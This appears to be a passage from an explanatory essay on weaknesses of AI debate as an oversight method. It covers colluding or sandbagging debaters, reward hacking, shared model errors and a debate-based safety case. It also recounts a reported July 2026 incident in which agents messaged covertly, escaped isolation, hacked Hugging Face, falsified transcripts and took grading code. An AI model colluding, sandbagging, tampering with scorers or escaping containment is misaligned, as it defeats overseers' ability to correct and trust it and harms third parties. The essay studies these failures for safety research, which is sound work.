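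Under the curability test, the omission counts as curable because either debater could have shown the judge the passage, but the reward gives neither of them a reason to do so. This problem comes from assigning the debaters their sides. Irving and colleagues' original game is less vulnerable because debaters choose their own answers, and one of them could win by saying that the question makes no sense.

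That leaves the judge to look for the missing evidence. The Sixth Circuit did this when it reopened Demjanjuk's case on its own initiative and appointed an investigator, who held hearings for about six months. Judges in AI debates have had far fewer means of investigating. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters, and in the April 2026 experiment, asking the oracle a few questions made the judges perform worse.

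## Debaters that hold back or work together

A customer's lawyer who has secretly agreed to help the shop might still question the witnesses and make a closing speech, but never show the jury the genuine receipt. Everyone in the room would see two sides arguing, though there would be no real contest.

A critic in an AI debate can likewise pretend to do its job. Suppose the proposer writes a program with a security hole, and the critic complains only about variable names. The two debaters may be colluding, with a spoken or unspoken understanding that they leave such holes alone. Or the critic may be exploration hacking on its own, which means avoiding well-rewarded behaviour in training so that training does not reinforce it. In this case, it holds back because being rewarded for reporting this hole would make it report others. It is also possible that neither debater noticed the hole, in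 which case neither has done anything wrong.

The judge reads the same transcript whether the debaters collude, the critic holds back, or both debaters are honest but share a blind spot. In the first two cases, an honest critic could have exposed the flaw, so under the curability test the corruption lies in the loss of that critic. Two honest debaters with the same blind spot are more like Bob facing an obfuscated argument, because they are free to object but can't identify the flaw.

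Developers can get some evidence of whether a critic is holding back or has a blind spot by asking it about the program outside the debate. A critic that points out the hole when asked alone, but not in the debate, is probably holding back. If it misses the hole both times, a blind spot is more likely, though a model that hides its ability might also do this.

### A critic that deferred on health questions

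In a post from September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested whether training would correct a critic that holds back. The critic, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had to agree or disagree with a proposer's answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test covering many academic subjects. The proposer stayed fixed throughout and lied on a random half of the questions.

Before the main training, the researchers taught the critic to accept whatever the proposer said about health. They told the model to be uncritical on that subject, collected its responses, and trained it on those responses without the instruction. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly, so the critic probably didn't accept lies out of ignorance. The original model caught 56% of the lies about health, and the altered critic caught 8%.

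Reinforcement learning then gave the critic one point for each correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one, with a single exception. When the critic accepted a lie about health, the judge penalised it only with probability c, and otherwise awarded the point. The average rewards were therefore

accepting a lie about health: 1 − c

exposing it: 1

Honesty always scored highest, but only by a small margin when the judge was weak. Brown and colleagues set the judge's strength, c, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. At 0.1, exposing a lie scored only a tenth of a point more than accepting it.

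After 6,380 training steps, the critic still lagged behind a comparison critic that had received the same training but had never learned to defer. The gap was larger with weaker judges and remained even with a perfect one. In the last three checks under the perfect judge, the critic caught about 58%, 64% and then 74% of the lies about health, while the comparison critic had levelled off near 90%. These checks used only about 54 questions, but the critic's results were still improving when training ended, so its recovery was slow but had not stopped.

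Ordinary training might have been even slower. Wells and colleagues used an algorithm that compares several attempts at a question. Such an algorithm learns nothing when every attempt earns the same reward, as happens when a critic defers every time. Brown and colleagues chose a variant that still penalises the attempts when they all fail.

The weak judges were both more lenient and more erratic than the perfect judge, so it is not certain why they did worse. The researchers think leniency mattered more, but this experiment could not separate the two. They also tried two AI models as judges, and the critic recovered slightly less than it did under artificial judges that caught lies equally often. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that an AI judge keeps missing the same questions, so the critic loses nothing by deferring on those.

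These results show that a judge can favour honesty on every question and still correct a dishonest habit very slowly. That matters because developers want to use debate where judges are weak. The results don't show that AI models choose to hold back, since the researchers built the deference in and did not train the critic to think about its own training.

### A failure that looked like collusion

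Brown and colleagues then trained both debaters. They used Qwen3-30B, the model that Wells and colleagues had trained to debate mathematics, and first taught it to give convincing wrong answers on every subject. Two copies then debated MMLU questions for zero-sum rewards. The researchers instructed both copies to answer "A" to every health question, whether or not it was correct, and to answer normally on everything else. The copies could change their answers during the debate. The judge was either an answer key or one of several Qwen3 models of different sizes.

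The proposer's accuracy climbed back towards the original model's level on the other subjects, but it recovered much more slowly on health, especially in longer debates. This is what one would expect if the copies were helping each other to fail, since every extra turn gives them another chance to settle on "A" and turn the judge against whichever copy had not chosen it first.

But the researchers ruled out collusion after finding that the debaters agreed less often on health questions than on other subjects. The transcripts supported this. The debaters often gave away their reasons for picking a wrong answer, and the judges penalised them for it. So the debaters were being punished for sabotage during training, yet their health answers hardly improved.

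With other explanations ruled out, Brown and colleagues suspected that the instruction to underperform had stopped learning from spreading between subjects. Normally, a model that learns to answer honestly about history also becomes more honest about health. Only about 14% of the training questions concerned health, or roughly 4,600 of the 32,768 debates in a run. The researchers tested their explanation by changing the mix of questions.

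| Share of training questions about health | Debaters told to underperform on health | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Health barely improved | Health recovered almost as well as other subjects |
| 14% | Health recovered much more slowly than other subjects | Both recovered quickly |
| 50% | Both recovered at the same, slower rate | Both recovered quickly |

The researchers call the effect generalisation splitting. Their intuitive explanation is that, on a health question, the model first reasons about how to underperform, so the rest of its thinking takes place in a context where it has had little practice at answering correctly. Doing something different beforehand is not enough to cause the split, which did not appear when the researchers had the debaters write haikus before answering health questions.

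The agreement rates alone would not rule out collusion. A lawyer who has sold out usually argues the case badly rather than conceding it in open court, and two colluding debaters could do the same while appearing to disagree. The even mix of questions is stronger evidence against collusion, because extra health questions should not have closed the gap if the debaters had been successfully protecting each other. The comparison is less informative about why longer debates made the problem worse, because the researchers averaged the results over two debate lengths.

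The experiment also does not show that AI debaters cannot collude. The models were small, answered quiz questions, were bad at sabotage, and attempted it because they were instructed to. The results do show that poor learning on one subject is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and that a clumsy attempt to hold back can survive training even when the judge notices it. Brown and colleagues could fix the problem by adding health questions because they had chosen health themselves, but a developer would not know which subject to add.

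### Cheating among teammates

Agents can also break the same rule without any agreement between them, because one copies another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a particular test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test.

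Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

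Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Agents got both a working method and a sign of approval from the file, and a rejection removes only the approval.

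A warning from an honest teammate worked much better when it came early. After reading the warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

These agents were teammates, and none of them gained anything by exposing another. A critic in a zero-sum debate does gain by objecting, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often debaters would copy each other. Vaid also did not train the models further during the experiments. If debaters can read past debates together with the verdicts, they can see which tricks have fooled the judge. Developers could keep those records away from the debaters, and delete a corrupted debate rather than just marking it as overturned. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the file would stop the cheating from spreading.

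### Why rivals should betray each other

Two debaters in a zero-sum game can gain reward only from each other, whereas companies that fix prices can all profit because their customers pay for it. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to take turns winning. Each wins half the time, which is no better than a fair contest between equals. Whenever it is Bob's turn to lose, he could win by pointing out Alice's error. If he stays silent, he loses the debate, just as he would with the tampering that made only Alice win.

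Bob could also expose the error by accident, and if he won that debate, the training algorithm would make him more likely to do it again. A companion post by Brown, Kirch and colleagues argues that the success of collusion therefore depends heavily on whether the debaters ever slip. Suppose a training run includes 30,000 debates in which the critic is keeping quiet about a flaw. Training would reward about thirty slips if the critic slips once in a thousand debates, but probably none if it slips once in a million.

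The zero-sum rule also applies only to the reward, and a model may have other aims. Holland and colleagues write a debater's overall aim as

U = Φ + λΨ

where Φ is its success in the debate, Ψ is some other result that it wants, and λ is how much it cares about that result. They studied one debater with a side aim, and not collusion, but the formula shows where the zero-sum argument can fail. The rule sets the two debaters' Φ against each other and does nothing about Ψ. In an example from Brown and colleagues, both debaters want security holes to remain in a company's code so that an AI system can later use them to escape. Suppose that exposing a hole would win Bob the debate for certain, while complaining about variable names wins 40% of the time. Silence is worth 0.4 + λΨ to him, so he prefers it whenever λΨ is greater than 0.6.

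Debaters are more likely to share an aim when they are copies of one model, because copies probably have the same goals. Irving and colleagues wanted copies so that neither side could tell lies too clever for the other to refute. But copies may also be able to cooperate without communicating, since each can work out what it would do in the other's position. If they do need to communicate, similar models may find it easier to hide messages in ordinary text.

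A further difficulty arises if one model plays both Alice and Bob and thinks about both sides at once, because its total reward is the same whoever wins and it loses nothing overall when Bob keeps quiet. The training algorithm still scores the two roles separately, and Brown and colleagues expect this to push each copy strongly to break any deal. They add that collusion between copies depends on the debaters realising they are copies and having aims that do not come from their separate instructions. Their debaters were always copies of one model, so their experiments cannot show whether copies collude more than different models do.

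Forecasts of how well debate will work usually leave this problem out. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used chess-style ratings to estimate how often weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. For a system rated 400 points above its supervisor, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 13.5% or less for the three other methods they tested. They acknowledge that their version of debate assumes two debaters who really oppose each other, and that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

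Irving and colleagues described a variation of debate that would make deals harder to keep, though they proposed it for another reason. A new agent would speak at each turn and receive a separate reward for its statement, so a later agent would have no reason to defend an earlier agent's lie. However, the judge would have to assess single statements, which can be much harder than deciding who won a whole debate.

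Another of their variations, which looks riskier, would let each debater read the other's internal calculations. An honest debater should then be able to detect an opponent's deliberate lies easily, but two colluding debaters could use the same access to communicate without the judge seeing.

### Errors that both debaters share

A developer worried about copies might choose a critic from a different company. This should make collusion less likely, but it does much less about shared blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same claims separately, and looked at how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both accept the same one is

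p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes. With one way of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims (an invented figure):

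same family: 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 ≈ 9.8%

different families: 0.04 + 0.26 × 0.16 ≈ 8.2%

If the developer kept the same family but found models that accepted only 15% of false claims, the rate of shared errors would fall to about 6.8%, so accuracy can matter more than variety. In actual measurements, pairing different families lowered this rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the verdicts and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

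Gorbett and colleagues' models did not argue with each other, and a debate might expose mistakes that separate verdicts hide. But a critic can attack only the errors it recognises, and zero-sum reward does not help it recognise more. This problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar errors, a trend that question difficulty does not seem to explain.

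Two models' shared errors can sometimes be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because the same pattern appears when both are right. Models trained to avoid contradicting themselves make mostly this kind of mistake, so the check is least useful for them, and they are the models developers would most like to use.

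### Guarantees that do not exist yet

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes exploration guarantees as a general safeguard against debaters that hold back. These guarantees are evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards by leaving some strategies untried. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting, and the one in this paper requires these guarantees.

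The reasoning is that a critic that hides a flaw gives up a win it could have had by reporting it. If developers can show that the critic is not giving up such wins, it is probably not hiding much. They would not have to determine the model's intentions or decide what counts as scheming. The same evidence would count against collusion, since colluding debaters also give up wins.

A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the judge. If the judge ignores reports of security holes, a critic loses nothing by staying silent about them. The guarantee also would not reveal a blind spot, because a debater cannot pass up a win it had no way to achieve.

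The sketch lists six ideas for obtaining such evidence:

| Idea | What developers would look for |
|---|---|
| Train a model to predict the gains from further exploration | A prediction that no high-reward options are left |
| Take the best of many attempts by a trusted model | Whether a modest amount of searching finds rewards that the debater has missed |
| Analyse the model's internal workings | Whether training stopped because play was good or because exploration failed |
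| Study how small changes to the training data would affect the model | Extra data that would raise reward by a surprising amount |
| Build models that hold back on purpose | Proof that some training technique reliably corrects them |
| Freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her | Whether Alice's reward stays high |

If Alice's reward barely falls while Bob keeps improving, she was probably playing as well as she could. But her reward will also stay high if Bob is colluding with her, because he isn't trying to beat her. The test would be more convincing if developers had trained Bob separately or had already seen him expose flaws of the same kind.

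The sketch does not claim that any of these ideas works. It says "we do not currently know how to get exploration guarantees" and calls this a major gap, though its authors are optimistic about the research. They strongly expect to need new methods for looking inside models. They describe their belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle at this stage as "mostly a hunch".

Brown and colleagues' experiments are an early attempt at the fifth idea, and they show how hard the evidence may be to interpret. The sketch would treat a plateau in training gains as one sign that the debaters had finished learning. In the self-play experiment, a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have seen mostly the recovery on other subjects, which made up 86% of the training questions. The researchers could see the slow progress on health because they measured that subject separately.

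Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests the more direct approach of training critics hard on flaws that people have planted or already know about. Developers then know what the critic should say, so they can reward it without relying on a weak judge. Redwood Research also suggests training a varied group of models on the best attempts from any of them, so that if one model were willing to report a flaw, all the others would learn to do the same.

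Planted flaws give the critic practice, but generalisation splitting may limit how far that practice carries over. A critic might learn to report every planted flaw and still conceal another kind, if it reasons differently about that kind. Developers could test for this by leaving some types of planted flaw out of training and checking whether the critic reports them. Brown and colleagues warn that penalising failed attempts to hold back can also teach a model to hold back more subtly, so a drop in detected cases does not necessarily mean that the model is doing it less.

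Two honest debaters would not be enough if the judge were working with one of them. In the safety case sketch, an AI model imitates human judges because people do not have time to read every debate. The sketch considers the possibility that this model might misrepresent human judgement in collusion with the system in training, and suggests testing the model to show that it is not capable of such deception. This may be easier to show for the judge than for the debaters, because the judge needs less ability, but the sketch leaves open whether the argument would hold for a sufficiently capable judge.

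## Securing the whole setup: a 2025 safety case and the OpenAI incidents of July 2026

Even if both debaters argue honestly and without holding back, a debate is only as reliable as the judge, the computers and the training process around it. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving set out what a developer would have to prove about all of these in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine a company that uses an AI agent, slightly more capable than people, for its AI research. The company wants to show that the agent will not sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results.

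The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it spends perhaps twelve hours doing work that would take people a week or two. It sends back the equivalent of a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. They use debate to score the agent's individual actions as well as the paper, and they keep training the agent on those scores for as long as it is in use.

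### Four claims and a tolerated error rate

The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

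Buhl and colleagues give no figures for ε′ or ε. Since nobody can tell which errors will remain, they assume that each one does as much harm as it can. The fourth claim then depends on serious harm requiring many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before each reset and 1% of them are bad, or about ten per run. If sabotaging a project takes fifty bad actions, a single run is very unlikely to be enough. But an agent that could carry its work over from one run to the next would reach fifty in about five runs.

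Christiano, one of the three people who proposed debate, calls a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Three quantities make this precise:

- ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can cost, compared with the best decision available.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted here in decisions.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. For example, if one decision can waste at most $10 of computing time and retraining happens every 100 decisions, a new bad habit can waste about $1,000 before training starts to correct it.

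If the debates always gave the right score, the agent's total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system would be at most of the order of

ρk√T

"Of the order of" means that the formula leaves out a constant multiplier. The square root matters because it grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per decision shrinks as the agent keeps learning. When the scores are sometimes wrong, Buhl and colleagues add a second term:

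ρk√T + ρε′T

The table uses invented values (ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1%) and takes the missing multiplier to be 1.

| Decisions (T) | Loss while learning (ρk√T) | Loss from wrong scores (ρε′T) | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.011 |

Most of the loss early in training comes from learning, but later almost all of it comes from wrong scores. The average loss never falls below 0.01, however long training continues, so the guarantee over a long deployment is about as reliable as the scores.

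### Assumptions about argument and about the setup

Some of the assumptions behind these numbers concern argument inside the debate. An honest debater must be able to beat an obfuscated argument, and human judges must usually get the small final questions right. It must also be possible to reach the truth by breaking a claim into smaller ones, which is not guaranteed. For example, Alice might use "safe" to mean "passed its tests" in one small claim and "cannot cause harm" in another. Each claim looks fine alone, so a judge who sees only one will not notice the switch. Buhl and colleagues say that cross-examination prevents this but that prover-estimator debate, the protocol they had in mind, does not. Better rules could therefore fix this by letting Bob put the two claims side by side.

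Other assumptions concern the setup, and each quantity in the formula depends on at least one of them.

| Quantity | What the setup has to provide | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | A datacentre that contains the agent | One decision can do harm outside, so ρ rises |
| k | Retraining that runs on schedule | Errors go uncorrected for longer, or for good |
| ε′ | A judge model that faithfully copies human judgement | Any number of scores can be wrong, so ε′ can rise to 1 |

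When ε′ reaches 1, the second term becomes ρT, the total if every decision incurs the greatest possible loss, so the formula provides no guarantee. Exploration guarantees fall between the two groups because they concern whether the debaters are really trying.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might switch off its own retraining or interfere with the reset, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same model. They suggest regular outside checks that the company is following its own procedure. But they mostly assume the setup is secure and do not argue for it. They name three threats (research sabotage, malicious code in the agent's output, and the agent's escape from the datacentre) and work through only the first. They conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

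### Ten thousand debates

The setup needs a separate argument because, unlike an ordinary judging error, a single setup failure can spoil every verdict. Suppose a company runs 10,000 debates and the judge makes independent mistakes 1% of the time. About 100 verdicts will be wrong, with a 95% chance that the number is between 80 and 120. Now suppose the judge makes no mistakes, but there is a 1% chance that an agent has corrupted the scoring and made all 10,000 verdicts wrong. The average number of wrong verdicts is still 100, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000.

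If the company's project can survive 500 wrong verdicts, it will almost certainly survive the independent mistakes, but the corrupted scoring process gives it a one in a hundred chance of failing completely. The average error rate is 1% in both cases, so a developer who reports only the average doesn't disclose whether the project faces that risk of complete failure.

Developers can estimate how often a judge errs by running trial debates with known answers, and more trials make the estimate more precise. But 10,000 clean trials do not rule out a flaw in the scoring software that no agent has yet found. Such a flaw could make all the answers wrong, and protocols that tolerate a small share of wrong answers do not help in that case.

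In the third claim, retraining corrects the agent when it starts to drift. If the scores are corrupt, continued training makes matters worse by pushing the agent towards whatever the corrupted process rewards.

### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, each on its own task in an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate without permission, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

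Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the answers the scorer checked for, but they thought it would also read their transcripts to check how they had found those answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search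 for solutions, but agrees that many carried on because of what they believed about the scorer. In fact, OpenAI's version did not check transcripts, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

The agents' plans for deceiving this imagined check closely match the ways of corrupting a debate. Some agents looked for ways to replace the program they were supposed to attack, which would be like replacing the evidence. Others tried to falsify the record of their own actions, and others planned to interfere with the grading. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. This appears to be new, since an earlier version of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases from across the industry, included no agent that had effectively erased evidence from its transcripts or disabled a monitor.

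On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, quotes an OpenAI account in which five agents, building on the work of others, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the activity targeted automated evaluation systems but did not affect the records those systems reviewed. METR could not check any of this, because its investigation stopped at 13 July.

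None of these events was a debate, so no opponent stood to gain by exposing the agents and no judge heard both sides. Hacking was also the assigned task in these tests, which probably led the agents to consider it as a way around other obstacles. OpenAI later found that a model could be over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in such a test when it ran with the instructions and software customers get. Developers therefore cannot use the incidents to estimate how often debaters would tamper with a debate.

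The OpenAI incidents are better evidence about how developers come to believe that a setup is secure. OpenAI had tested the isolated computers, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. The datacentre in the safety case would be stricter because it has no outside connection, but OpenAI's agents could use a shared service for installing software. That service was a reasonable convenience, and it gave the agents both their message board and their way out. It also meant that runs OpenAI counted as separate were not. The calculation about fifty bad actions fails when agents can pool their work in this way.

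OpenAI says that its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the system was not running on these tests. Although no agent had disabled it, its absence is as much a setup failure for the safety case as if one had.

People also saw signs of trouble and misread them, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. An internal team noticed messages between agents in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents using the message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, on-call staff saw no need to stop the test.

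In the examples that OpenAI published, a few agents recognised the activity as wrong and left, and others argued against particular plans on the message board. But those arguments reached only the other agents, many of which were taking part in the activity. Debaters likewise need a way to alert someone outside the contest, in case their opponent controls the judge.

### Reward hacking and reward tampering

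OpenAI calls the July cheating "reward hacking" and illustrates the term with an old example from a boat-racing game. An agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The scoring worked as programmed, but it rewarded the wrong behavior.

Reward tampering means altering the process that computes the reward, as opposed to exploiting its errors. In a 2019 paper, Tom Everitt and co-authors distinguished changes to the function that computes the reward from changes to the information that the function receives. In a debate, an agent that altered the judge model would be changing the function, while an agent that altered the transcript before it reached the judge would be changing the information.

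Usage of the terms "reward hacking" and "tampering" varies. OpenAI defines reward hacking as any unintended way of getting higher or easier rewards, which is broad enough to include tampering. Under the narrower definitions, its own cases fall fairly well into the two categories. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. This is reward hacking, because the scoring process stayed the same. Changing the evaluation settings on 19 July looks more like tampering, although the scores were test results rather than training rewards.

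Retrieving the private grading code changes nothing and gains the agent nothing by itself, but it shows the agent what the scorer will check. P&ID gained a similar advantage from Nigeria's confidential legal papers.

If these two terms already separated the forged receipt from the paid juror, AI researchers would have little use for the legal distinction. They do much of the work, but they sort by what the agent did to the scoring process, while the curability test sorts by what an honest opponent could have done about it. The two can come apart:

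| | An honest opponent could expose it in time | An honest opponent could not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward hacking** | A made-up quotation, when the opponent still has a turn | A new attack in the last turn, after a false show of agreement |
| **Reward tampering** | A forged sentence in the stored copy of a story, when the opponent has an untouched copy the judge will consult | A judge model that an agent has altered to favour one side |

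A developer needs both answers. Any tampering means that security has failed and that other debates may be affected, even if an alert opponent caught it in this one. If no opponent could expose the wrongdoing, better debaters will not solve the problem, even with perfect security.

A critic that colludes with the proposer does not fit in the table. It gives up reward by staying silent, so it is not reward hacking, and it leaves the scoring process alone, so it is not reward tampering. Its counterpart in law is the lawyer who secretly sells out a client, one of Miller's main examples, so the comparison with fraud covers a case that the two existing terms miss. For tampering with the judge, the record or the reward, "reward tampering" is clearer than "extrinsic fraud" and has fewer conflicting precedents.

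### When the verdict has already changed the model

A court that reopens a judgment, for example under Rule 60, can order the winner to return the money or land. A corrupted verdict discovered in training is harder to reverse, because the training algorithm has already used it to adjust the model.

OpenAI's experience suggests how such a change can outlast its cause. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July activity. Training reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the later tests. In early July, staff cleared the agents' first message board by rebuilding the service, without fully understanding what the board was. By 8 July agents had built another. OpenAI's technical report notes that these agents came from a model that had trained while the earlier board was in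 use. The model apparently retained what it had learned about leaving messages.

Four remedies are available, and they repair different things.

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void the verdict and debate again | A decision that nobody has acted on yet | Anything the model learned from the verdict | Another debate and some delay |
| Retrain from an earlier saved copy | What the model learned after that copy | The flaw that allowed the corruption | All useful training since then |
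| Hold several debates on each output | Independent mistakes | Corruption common to all the debates | Several times the computing, and more good work rejected |
| Keep independent records of the setup | Nothing directly | The damage itself | Storage, security and skilled investigation |

Voiding a verdict works well when debate serves only as a check. The company has to repair the judge before holding the debate again, and recall any code it has already released on the judge's approval.

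Retraining from a checkpoint, an earlier saved copy of the model, comes closest to undoing a judgment. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every day and discovers on day 60 that an agent has changed the judge's settings. If the change happened on day 41, the developer can return to the copy from day 40 and lose twenty days of training. But if nobody recorded the change and the last full inspection was on day 10, the latest copy the developer can trust is fifty days old. The developer also has to fix the judge before retraining, or the new model may learn to tamper with it too.

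Keeping the model and training the bad habit out with correct scores could take a long time. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the deferential critic was still recovering after thousands of steps under a perfect judge. Going back to a clean copy avoids waiting for that recovery and having to judge when it is complete.

OpenAI went further than either. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the model family it held mainly responsible and locked away the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found one more saved copy from the same family on 29 July and shut that down too. Derived models are a little like the buyers of Richardson's land, who came to depend on a judgment they had no part in. Courts protect such buyers for the sake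 of finality, but a developer has no reason to protect a derived model and has to find every copy.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays" to its research. A smaller company, or one facing closer competition, might be tempted to keep the affected model despite the risk.

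Repeated debates are part of the safety case itself. Buhl and colleagues would have a specially trained checker debate each research paper n times, and would use the paper only if it passed every time. Suppose a false paper has a 20% chance of passing one debate. If the debates are independent, its chance of passing five is

0.2⁵ = 0.032%

But suppose there is also a 1% chance that an agent has corrupted something common to all five, such as the judge model, so that a false paper always passes. The chance becomes

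0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00032 ≈ 1.03%

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the setup, and even a thousand debates could not bring the total below 1%. More debates would also reject more sound papers, since a sound paper that passes each debate 95% of the time would pass all five only 77% of the time. Once a few debates have dealt with ordinary mistakes, a developer would do better to spend money on protecting the judge than on more debates.

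### Records that the agents cannot change

The other remedies depend on records, because a developer needs them to know which verdicts to void and which saved copy is clean. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep logs of what agents did, documentation of the system, and information about the tools the agents used, and make these available to investigators. For debate, the list should also include the version of the judge in each debate, its instructions, every change to the settings, and the reward that each verdict produced. The software that writes these records has to run where the agents cannot reach it. Otherwise the agents may falsify the records, as some did with their transcripts in July.

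Someone then has to read the records. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining some 1,300 transcripts from about a week of activity, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates and questions and could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says the report notes any removal that matters to its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

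Comments on the LessWrong copy of METR's report also object that the investigators relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the incident. The commenters quote a footnote in which METR says that one of these AI analysts failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. A second analyst suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the message board had given their approval. METR found no specific evidence that either analyst had played down the deception on purpose. Even so, an investigator that shares a suspect's blind spots is a poor choice, for the same reason that a critic with those blind spots is. A model from another developer would be better, but OpenAI would then have to let a competitor's system read transcripts that it considers confidential.
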